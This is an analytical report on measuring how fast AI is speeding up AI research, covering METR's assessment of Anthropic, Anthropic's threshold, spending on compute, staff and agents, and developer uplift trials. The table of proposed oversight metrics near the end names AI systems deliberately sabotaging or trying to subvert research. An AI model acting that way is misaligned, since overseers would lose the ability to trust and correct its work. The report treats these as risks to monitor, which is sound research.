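Even in a full year of data, a one-time jump can also look like a faster rate of progress. Suppose progress stays at 1 point a month throughout, but halfway through the year a new kind of model raises the scores of that release and all later ones by 6 points. A straight line fitted to the twelve monthly releases then has a slope of about 1.8 points a month instead of 1. Jumps of about this size do happen, as when Mythos Preview scored 5.8 AECI points above the trend of Anthropic's earlier models.

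Public data already show one clear speedup in AI progress, which came with reasoning models. Epoch AI tested several curves on data from 2023 onward and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, including the ECI and METR's time horizon. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best across those three measures. But several other accelerating curves also did well on each individual measure, so it's unclear from these data whether progress moved to a new steady rate or is still speeding up.

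### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, draws on far more data than outsiders usually get. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly for data analysis.

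Anthropic also shared benchmark scores for models it had not released. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that it is useful to know when most Anthropic employees got access to each model, because this puts unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. METR worked from scores and records and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace.

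METR's overall conclusion is more cautious than that interval. Most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them. They also limited the conclusion to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable results. News coverage tended to omit this limit. AP (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

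The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. According to Brinsa, METR also tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the same choice that led to three different histories in the invented example above. The estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

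When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible explanations for the gap. The Anthropic-only analysis may understate how well the company was doing earlier, which would make 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the data from all developers would be a poor guide to Anthropic's progress. The published numbers aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

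Including newer, unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document. This made it harder to argue that Mythos Preview was a single step up and that the rate had otherwise stayed the same. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; "RSI" is recursive self-improvement) explains that someone could make that argument from public models alone. METR also considers a lasting change in the trend more plausible than a single jump.

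Mowshowitz also says that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result. Overall, the evidence favours a real speed-up on well-specified tasks, but an estimate of 1.4 is about as defensible as one of 1.9.

### Ruling out training compute

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to the passage of the assessment that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic shared figures for training compute in each domain and separate metrics for pre-training and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. METR could therefore look at compute directly instead of guessing at it from a model's price or speed, as outsiders have to.

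Growth in training compute could explain the rising slope only if it sped up around October 2025. A company that increases its training compute fourfold every year gains roughly the same number of points from it each year.

A rough calculation shows how much faster compute would have had to grow to explain the speedup on its own. On METR's graph, the recent AECI trend is about 29 points a year, which makes the old one about 15. If 15 points correspond to a tenfold increase in training compute, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate for the public ECI, the extra 14 points a year would require compute's annual growth factor to be more than eight times as large as before. A company whose compute had been growing fourfold a year would have needed more than thirtyfold growth. The AECI is a different index and the conversion is only approximate, but a change that large should be obvious in a company's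 own records.

Compute could still have mattered in other ways. A company might move a larger share of it into reinforcement learning, where it may raise benchmark scores more. Some methods also help more in larger training runs, so ordinary growth in compute can produce gains that look like better research. METR saw figures relevant to the first possibility, but readers of the public version cannot use them to check it.

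### Why METR credits AI with most of it

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR gives other factors a larger role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. METR thinks AI is the main reason progress has stayed at the faster pace since then.

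This would fit Anthropic's growing use of AI, which did much less of the company's research in October 2025 than a year later. AI is therefore a more plausible explanation for the recent progress than for the original break. But this argument rests only on timing, and many other things also changed at Anthropic over that year. METR's reasons for the attribution are redacted, according to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

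The public evidence is mostly what employees told METR. One researcher recalled that colleagues used to skip some experiments that would take a day or two of work, and said that they test many more ideas now that AI helps. In informal Slack polls in October, respondents estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model sped up their own work about twelvefold. METR regarded these polls as very loose evidence. The polls were also about researchers' productivity, which would have to much more than double for overall progress to double.

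Other employees gave different reasons. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of short posts on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) noted that two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring. One of the two called it probably the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted it. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

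METR's staff saw evidence that readers cannot see, so their 80% estimate deserves more weight than an outsider's guess. It is still subjective, because they did not derive it by comparing research teams with and without AI or by subtracting the contributions of other inputs one at a time.

The 80% figure is also easy to misread. Suppose it is AI's share of the additional progress. Progress rose to 1.9 times the old rate, a gain of 0.9, so AI contributed 0.72. Without AI, the rate would be 1.18, which means AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be (1.9 / 1.18). If AI's share were only 50%, the figure would be 1.3. METR's estimates therefore support the claim that Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before better than the claim that AI has doubled Anthropic's progress.

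### What the redactions hide

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold details that could help other AI developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

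METR says it saw evidence it could not describe, including important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The lack of published estimates of algorithmic progress particularly limits growth accounting, because they are the residual that outsiders have been trying to work out from sparse public data. Anthropic could calculate them from its own records of compute and experiments. With those estimates, readers could check whether methods began to improve faster in late 2025, and whether the improvement continued as AI took on more of the research.

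Publishing everything might not have ended the argument, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations are unsure what to make of it. METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Readers have to take much of the estimate on trust, though none of this suggests that it is wrong.

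### Other explanations

The best public argument against crediting AI draws on the history of OpenAI's models. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) makes it while discussing METR's assessment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page begun in 2024. On the public ECI, the rate of progress at the frontier roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. The results for each company show that OpenAI accelerated then, but Anthropic did not. Anthropic's rate also doubled once, about a year later, in late 2025. nostalgebraist asks why the second doubling should need a new cause, when Anthropic may just have been later to use reinforcement learning for reasoning on a large scale.

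Nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's 2024 doubling, because agents were not good enough then. OpenAI's trend also stayed roughly straight after that break, so a faster rate can last without AI doing the research. The fact that Anthropic's new rate has lasted is therefore weaker evidence that AI caused it.

Anthropic had reasoning models before late 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is in Ho and colleagues' data. So nostalgebraist's explanation requires a large increase in the scale or quality of this training, not just its introduction. METR saw Anthropic's metrics for reinforcement learning and still judged that AI was the main cause by October 2026. It also accepts that other factors were important at the start, so METR and nostalgebraist mostly disagree about what has kept progress going during 2026.

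More evidence from OpenAI would help decide between them. OpenAI keeps its own version of the ECI, and its agents now work more hours than its staff. If that kind of assistance greatly speeds up progress, OpenAI's index should eventually show a second break after the one in 2024. nostalgebraist finds only the 2024 break on the public ECI, which covers released models. This is weak evidence against AI as the explanation at Anthropic, because heavy use of agents is recent and detecting a change takes at least about a year of results. OpenAI may also need growing AI assistance just to keep its trend straight as ideas get harder to find.

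Faster progress from new training methods might also fade. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecasting post, argues that if growth comes from scaling up reinforcement learning, the pace depends on how long companies can keep scaling it, which is probably not much more than another year. If progress at Anthropic slowed even as agents improved and were more widely used, that would favour new training methods as the explanation.

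Another possibility is that Anthropic started building larger models. Mythos Preview belongs to a new family of models that are larger than the earlier Opus models. Opus 4.7, a later release from the older family, scored only about 1 AECI point above the old trend. If AI had already sped up all of Anthropic's research, Opus 4.7 should arguably have benefited too.

A jump at Mythos Preview can account for part of METR's estimate, but the trend after the jump is still faster than before. dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's graph with different trend lines. With a new slope starting at the jump, the new slope is 1.63 times the old one. If the new slope starts ten weeks later, to allow time for Mythos Preview to affect research, it is 1.69 times the old one. dprkay suspects that acceleration was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently.

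The larger-model explanation seems to conflict with METR's findings on compute. If Anthropic had simply used far more compute on Mythos Preview, METR should have seen training compute rise above its trend. dprkay suggests that both could hold if Mythos Preview was on the compute trend and the Opus models released after it were well below it. That would explain why Opus 4.7 looked ordinary without requiring compute to grow faster overall.

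Tuning to benchmarks is harder to rule out. If a company trains its models on tasks that resemble the tests, their scores will rise faster than their general usefulness. People also design new benchmarks in response to what current models can do, so dprkay wonders whether indices like the ECI tend to form straight lines for reasons unrelated to research. METR replies partly by limiting its claim to well-specified tasks and saying that the link to broader abilities is uncertain. Its judgment also relied on evidence other than benchmarks, much of it redacted.

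Better tests would help, but they are getting hard to make. METR says that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning the best models already get nearly everything right. METR researchers describe a similar problem with public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The rest of the paper's title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

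Finally, the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Brinsa reports that a relatively weak stretch for Anthropic before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger than it is. The recent progress would still be real, but less of it would be unusual by the company's longer-run standards.

### Anthropic's threshold

The comparison period also matters for policy because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". In Cotra's paraphrase of the July 2026 version, the threshold has two conditions. First, Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI R&D. Second, the acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating that work rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

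The words "or expects" mean that Anthropic doesn't have to wait a year for a clear statistical result. "Fastest sustained rate" makes the first condition harder to meet, because a slow stretch in the comparison period doesn't lower the rate to beat. METR's ratio of 1.9 compares recent progress with progress over the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic sustained a faster rate during part of that period, the threshold ratio is lower than 1.9.

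Anthropic's evidence on this question has changed quickly. Its February 2026 risk report relied heavily on a staff survey, which METR found provided little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence from elsewhere. It recommended that Anthropic also report indicators that would give earlier warning.

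Anthropic's August 2026 report kept its rating of the risk from automated R&D at "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by an outside reader, noted that the company expressed less confidence than before because models had saturated its best task-based tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

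The private version of the report was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was slightly below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, though an overall acceleration above two seemed plausible. METR, which had access to the underlying figures, calculated that one leading indicator pointed to an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

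METR is right about this, because a difference of 0.03 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any of these estimates. The indicator therefore could not show which side of the threshold Anthropic was on. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

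Anthropic has since moved closer to that position. Shortly before METR published its assessment, the company said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks the company has already met it. METR's best estimate of about two barely meets the first condition, and the lower estimates do not meet it. Whether the second condition is met depends on how much of the doubling AI has to explain. METR's 80% is enough if AI only needs to be a plausible main cause, but a factor of about 1.6 falls short if AI has to double progress by itself.

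## Which inputs to AI research can be counted?

Applying Anthropic's threshold requires separating AI's effect from that of growth in compute and other inputs, so those inputs have to be counted. Outsiders have only partial figures for human researchers, experiment compute and AI labour. They have rough numbers for staff, occasional totals for compute and, since mid-2026, quite a lot of information from OpenAI about how heavily its researchers use agents. They have almost nothing on how any frontier company divides its research budget between people, experiments and agents, so the figures are hard to combine into one index.

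### Researchers

Cunningham and colleagues assume that the number of human researchers triples every year. This is the top of the range in the estimates they collected, in which total staff at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. But total staff includes salespeople and lawyers, so a company that expanded only its sales team would appear to be expanding its research. Even "researcher" is a loose term, since OpenAI uses it for anyone in its research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

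Headcount also gives every employee the same weight. Suppose a company has 100 senior scientists who each cost $1 million a year and 400 engineers who each cost $250,000, so each group accounts for half the payroll. If the company doubles the number of engineers and hires no scientists, headcount grows 1.8-fold. Weighting each group's growth by its share of pay gives only 1.4-fold growth (log growth of 0.5 × ln 2 = 0.35). The second figure is better if pay reflects what people contribute to research, which is far from certain because companies bid against each other for a few famous researchers.

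*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies report the number of researchers by team and seniority, leaving out product, marketing and legal staff. It also suggests measuring how performance varies between researchers, using data such as salaries, code contributions or the compute budgets managers give them. None of these performance measures is very good, because long unproductive stretches can precede a breakthrough and it's hard to separate one person's contribution from the team's.

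Headcount is not a reliable sign of automation either. It would eventually fall if agents replaced researchers, but before that, agents may make each remaining human task more valuable, which would give companies a reason to hire more people.

### Experiment compute

The best public figures for experiment compute come from financial documents. According to investor documents that journalists saw in September 2024, OpenAI's compute costs for that year were $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. The research figure was amortised, or spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed a period of two years, and so estimated that OpenAI actually spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024, and $5 billion on research and training combined.

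Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for OpenAI's released models. For GPT-4.5, it assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 chips ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The estimates for all the models came to about $500 million, or 10% of the total. Epoch AI got the other 90% by subtraction, so it includes not only experiments at various scales but also basic research, training runs for models that OpenAI never released, and synthetic data generation.

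This estimate is rough, but its main conclusion is fairly safe. If OpenAI had spread its research costs over three years instead of two, the share of final runs would be about 8%. If final runs had cost twice Epoch AI's estimate, their share would still be only 20%.

Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs took 22.6% of the total at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. These companies spent $141 million and $216 million on research compute, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion, so final runs can account for a minority of the spending even without an enormous budget.

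These are all shares of spending, not computation. Chips sit idle more during experiments than during a carefully tuned final run, because jobs fail and researchers stop to look for bugs. Experiments therefore make up a smaller share of a company's computation than of its spending.

There is less evidence on how fast research compute is growing. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's spending on it rose 1.8-fold, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues assume that experiment compute triples every year, because the supply of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. For OpenAI's research compute to have tripled on that spending, the price of compute would have had to fall 40% in a year. If it fell by less, as it may have, OpenAI's experiment compute grew more slowly than the industry's supply of chips.

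In 2026 OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. That total includes the chips that serve customers, and the share that goes to research may have risen or fallen. Outsiders can also estimate a company's total compute from the power its data centres draw, as Epoch AI does for OpenAI, but power use doesn't show what the chips are used for.

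### Research inference compute

Research inference compute is the compute companies use to run AI systems that do research work, and it has grown faster than any other input. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on any company's spending in this category.

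OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used by agents had grown 100-fold by July, but it did not publish the share itself, and growth accounting needs both. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it cannot exceed 100%. A rise from 0.01% to 1% would mean that agents were still a minor use of chips in July, while a rise from 0.5% to 50% would mean that they were using half of OpenAI's research compute.

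OpenAI's figures for agent use per researcher are more informative. OpenAI values the agents' work at the API list prices that outside customers pay.

| Period | Measure | Agent use |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-August 2026 | Median researcher | over $600 a day |
| Mid-August 2026 | 90th-percentile researcher | over $7,000 a day |
| October 2026 | Median researcher | $2,400 a day |
| November 2026 report | Heaviest users | up to $23,000 a day |

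The October median comes from The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), and the figure for the heaviest users comes from Udinmwen. The median quadrupled in about two months, which fits Emberson's finding in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

Other measures of the same activity grew at different rates. Agents' running time rose from 3.1 workdays per human workday in mid-August to 5.7 per researcher in October, or about 1.8-fold, while median spending rose fourfold. Agents seem to have used more tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per hour, or researchers switched to more expensive models. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. By OpenAI's count, the increase was 56-fold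 in research and 27-fold in engineering.

Running time, token use and spending do not measure useful work. An agent that runs all night and makes no progress increases all three, while a better model may finish the same job with a tenth of the tokens.

OpenAI also tracks agent use relative to human labour costs. At list prices, the median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day, or $552,000 over a year of 230 working days, which is about as much as an employee whose pay and overheads total $550,000. For a hypothetical research staff of 2,000, this would be $1.1 billion a year. The actual total for a staff that size would be higher, because a minority of very heavy users pulls the average well above the median.

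OpenAI's own costs are probably lower than list prices. Epoch AI considers a 50% profit margin on OpenAI's 2024 inference plausible. At that margin today, $2,400 of agent use would cost OpenAI about $1,200, but agents are no longer negligible beside salaries. Cunningham and colleagues left research inference out of their estimate of effort growth because they thought its share of spending was probably still low. That was reasonable for the historical period they studied, but it is becoming hard to defend for late 2026.

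Researchers' own valuation of agents suggests the same conclusion. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The choice was hypothetical, and someone who actually had to dismiss two of five colleagues might choose differently.

### Data

Data is the least documented input. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what AI companies spend on it and suggest deriving some from the accounts of suppliers such as Scale AI and Surge AI. Supplier revenue would miss any data a company makes for itself. The company's own accounts record the cost of generating synthetic data as compute, and the wages of employees who write exercises for a model as labour.

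The division between data and research effort is partly a convention. Cunningham and colleagues leave data out of their index of research effort and treat it as raising capabilities directly, as training compute does. Under that division, payments to experts for writing exercises count as data, but a company that reports one figure for "data" may also include the salaries of the researchers who chose which exercises to buy.

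### Is AI labour an input or a gain in productivity?

How an accountant treats AI labour can determine whether research appears to have become more productive. Suppose a company's researchers and experiment compute together triple in a year, and agents take on enough work that true research effort grows fivefold. If the return to research is 1 and the pace of progress has had time to adjust, algorithmic efficiency also grows fivefold. The table shows what three accountants would conclude about this company.

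| Inputs counted | Growth of counted effort | Growth of efficiency | Apparent gain in productivity | Apparent return to research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and experiments | 3-fold | 5-fold | 67% | 1.46 |
| The same, plus agents by the chips they use | 4-fold | 5-fold | 25% | 1.16 |
| The same, plus agents by the work they do | 5-fold | 5-fold | none | 1.00 |

If agents are left out of the inputs, people and experiments appear to have become 67% more productive. Counting all of the agents' work removes that productivity gain, and the speed-up appears as growth in inputs instead. Counting only the chips that agents run on gives a productivity gain between zero and 67%, because the number of chips doesn't reflect improvements in the models.

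Whether to count AI agents as an input depends on the question. Leaving them out helps measure how much more the company gets out of its people and experiments, while counting them helps show whether ideas are getting harder to find, which a growing supply of AI labour would otherwise hide. A flat residual is therefore not evidence that AI is failing to speed up research, since AI's contribution may have been counted among the inputs.

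Mixing the methods is a mistake because it counts the agents twice, once in the return to research and again in effort. The test for acceleration multiplies the return by the growth of effort. With the return from the top row and the effort growth from the bottom row, the product is 1.46 × ln 5 = 2.36, which predicts that efficiency will grow more than tenfold a year, while the true figure is fivefold.

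Anthropic's threshold is similarly ambiguous. In Cotra's paraphrase, it separates automation from growth in compute, but agents run on compute. If a company doubles its chips and uses all the new ones to run agents, the resulting speed-up comes from both automation and more compute. It is probably sensible to count chips as automation only if they run agents, rather than experiments or training. Applying this reading would require a breakdown of compute that no frontier company publishes.

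### Why spending shares can stand in for elasticities

Combining the inputs requires a weight for each one, ideally its elasticity. Nobody has measured these elasticities directly, so Cunningham and colleagues use each input's share of research spending instead.

Suppose a company spends $40 million on researchers, $50 million on experiments and $10 million on agents. If it minimises its costs, it shifts money between them until the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount of research effort, as in Solow's method. Raising researchers, experiments or agents by 1% then costs $400,000, $500,000 or $100,000, so their effects on research effort are in the ratio of 4 to 5 to 1. Raising all three by 1% raises research effort by 1%, so the three effects add up to 1%. The elasticities are therefore 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the same as the spending shares.

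The argument fails when a company cannot buy as many chips as it wants. The last chip is then worth more than its price, and the spending share understates how much compute matters. If each chip in the example were worth twice its price, the $60 million of compute should count as $120 million, which would raise its share from 60% to 75%.

Chips do seem to be scarce. In August 2026 OpenAI tightened security rules for its Astra models, and the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on them fell 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed chips. A company with plenty of spare chips would have had less reason to reassign them so quickly.

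The share of spending that goes to agents can also overstate their importance if researchers don't pay for them out of their own budgets. Researchers may then run agents on tasks barely worth the effort of describing, so the last dollar of agent use adds less than the last dollar of salary. Valuing agents at list prices instead of cost could also double their apparent share of the budget. Companies that own their chips have to set an internal price for using them. Z.ai's disclosed figure avoids this by covering only payments to outside providers, so it leaves out the hardware that Z.ai owns.

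Rapid change is a third difficulty, and it may be the worst one for 2026. In the invented example below, spending on agents grows 50-fold in a year while all prices stay the same.

| Input | Spending at start | Spending at end | Share at start | Share at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | $45 million | $67.5 million | 45% | 30% |
| Experiments | $54 million | $108 million | 54% | 48% |
| Agents | $1 million | $50 million | 1% | 22% |

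Research effort grew 1.8-fold when calculated with the shares from the start of the year, and 3.7-fold with those from the end. Updating the shares continuously gives about 2.3-fold, the same as the growth in total spending. Companies would need to report shares at least quarterly, because annual accounts are too infrequent for an input that doubles every month.

Even with continuous updating, measured research effort doesn't change if a company moves chips from experiments to agents while its budget and all prices stay the same. The method assumes that each chip was equally useful in either place when the company moved it. It misses the agents' improvement, which made the move attractive.

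Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by adjusting inference compute for the capability of the models. Their evidence implies that one more point on the ECI is equivalent to 16% to 35% more inference compute. Over a gain of 10 points, this compounds to between 4.5-fold and 20-fold, so most growth in AI labour could come from better models rather than more chips. They warn that the adjustment is out of date and combines two studies that covered different tasks and model generations. The wide range also suggests that nobody yet knows how to count AI labour.

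A company's spending shares still provide some information even if it misjudges its own research. They reflect how valuable its managers believe each input is, and managers at a frontier company know more about this than outsiders do.

### Why no price index fits

Another option is to divide total research spending by a price index rather than count each input separately, as statistical agencies routinely do for whole industries. But in AI research, computing power gets cheaper quickly while salaries do not, and no existing index combines the two in the right proportions.

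Imagine a company that spends $50 million on researchers and $50 million on compute, and doubles both in a year. Salaries rise 10%, so it employs 1.8 times as many people. The price of compute halves, so it gets four times as much compute. Using a geometric mean with equal weights, research effort grows 2.7-fold. The next table shows how other ways of adjusting for prices would change this result, and what return to research they would imply if algorithmic efficiency tripled.

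| Price adjustment | Growth of research effort | Implied return to research |
|---|---|---|
| General inflation of 3% | 1.9-fold | 1.7 |
| Index weighted by the company's own spending | 2.7-fold | 1.1 |
| Price of compute only | 4-fold | 0.8 |

The spending figures are identical in every row. An analyst who adjusted them for general inflation would think research was yielding large returns, while one who adjusted them for the price of compute would think returns were diminishing.

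An index built for one company won't fit another that spends more of its money on chips, and it won't fit the same company for long if its budget is shifting. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask companies to construct their own. Agents make this harder, because a price list doesn't show how much a model does with each token. If a new model does twice as much per token at the same price per token, the price of AI labour has halved.

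### What companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues give a list of the figures they would like to have. Most are totals that a finance department could produce.

| Quantity | Request to companies |
|---|---|
| Researchers | Staff by seniority, with researchers separate from engineers |
| Experiment compute | Spending by research area over time |
| Research inference compute | Spending by research area over time |
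| Total research spending | An annual figure with a matching price index |
| Data | Annual spending |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Training compute of models released since 2024, including post-training |
| AI's contribution | Share of technical advances that AI produced |

They also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be guesses, but they would provide a check on spending shares that doesn't assume the company minimises its costs.

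Chan and colleagues cover more ground, because they are also interested in whether people can still oversee the research. They propose 14 metrics.

| Type | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI performance on research tasks; comparisons of AI, humans and mixed teams; whether oversight catches deliberate sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; yearly gains in compute efficiency |
| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's role in high-stakes decisions |
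| Operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-produced work; attempts by AI systems to subvert research |
| Organisation | Researcher headcount and performance; division of compute between uses; compute's share of research spending; what AI systems may do without approval |

The most useful figures for growth accounting are the division of compute between uses and compute's share of research spending. Together they would give the missing weight for AI labour. If compute were 70% of research spending and agents used 10% of the compute, the weight would be 7%. Chan and colleagues think companies could track both figures relatively easily. Compute's share of spending is less useful alone, because it would rise whether a company was replacing people with agents or just running bigger experiments.

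Companies have several reasons not to publish such figures. Detailed records of researchers' time could show competitors what a company has managed to automate and where it is weak. Performance targets could reveal its research strategy. Publishing salaries invites public criticism and resentment among colleagues. A company that is behind its rivals may not want to show how slowly its efficiency is improving, and high defect rates in AI-written work would raise doubts about safety. A finding that people working with AI do much better than AI alone would undermine the marketing of autonomous agents, while a finding that AI does better alone may make the public worry about jobs or loss of control.

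Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the more sensitive figures in confidence and possibly publish only industry totals. Those totals would help show whether the field as a whole is putting more into research. An auditor checking a claim about one company, such as METR's estimate for Anthropic, would still need that company's own accounts.

The secrecy argument is also weaker for some figures than for others. OpenAI has already published what its median researcher spends on agents and how fast agents' share of research compute has grown. If it also published the share itself, rounded to the nearest 5% and six months late, competitors would learn little more than they can already infer.

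Companies may disclose some of this information anyway when they list on the stock market. Denain and Wu say that listing documents have been their best source on compute spending, and they were hoping for more when OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX went public. But these documents usually report research spending as a total, which doesn't show how much went to chips that run experiments and how much to chips that run agents.

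## How much faster do researchers work with AI?

Figures for chips and tokens show how heavily researchers use agents, but not how much more work agents help them do. The cleanest way to measure researcher uplift is to forbid AI on randomly chosen tasks and compare how long tasks take with and without it. METR did this with software developers in early 2025 and found that AI slowed them down. Most evidence since then points to a speed-up, but it comes largely from surveys and company records, which are easier to misread than a trial. An uplift of around 2x at frontier companies by mid-2026 fits this evidence best, though 1.5x or 3x would fit nearly as well.

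### The 2025 trial

METR's trial ran from February to June 2025 with 16 developers, who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks in advance, such as bugs to fix. METR then randomly chose, for each task, whether the developer could use AI, and the developer recorded how long the work took. Random assignment should have made the two groups of tasks about equally hard.

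A later update by METR (2026) reported that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers believed that AI had cut their time by about 20%. Fortune reported that the result surprised the developers and METR's researchers, Joel Becker and Nate Rush.

The slowdown result is now out of date, because the developers used early-2025 models. They also knew their own code so well that they had less to gain from help than a newcomer would. The gap between how fast they thought they were and how fast they actually were still matters, because so much of the newer evidence consists of people's own estimates.

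### Developers who don't want to work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Its 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks. The last column of the table gives the change in time as uplift, where 1 means no effect.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
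| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both intervals from the second trial are consistent with AI having no effect. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to risk being randomly assigned to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for this reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

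A trial can understate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks that suit it best. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. With AI, seven of them take nine hours each and the other three take two hours each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 69, a saving of 31%. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, METR sees only the other seven, where AI saves 10%.

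Tasks that developers abandon can have a similar effect. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. If people give up on the slowest tasks when they have no AI, the measured average time without AI will be too short.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken, because they did other work while they waited. METR thinks these problems affected only a minority of developers and tasks. But the developers missing from the study are the most enthusiastic users of AI, and they probably most resemble researchers at an AI company.

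METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the refusals by giving every participant AI. Everyone in this pilot worked on the same task, speeding up a script for fine-tuning (giving a trained model further training). METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

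That is a big difference between two models from the same company, but it doesn't show how much faster people work with either model than with none. Agents are also unusually good at making code run faster because each attempt gets a clear score, so the gain on ordinary research is probably smaller.

### What staff report

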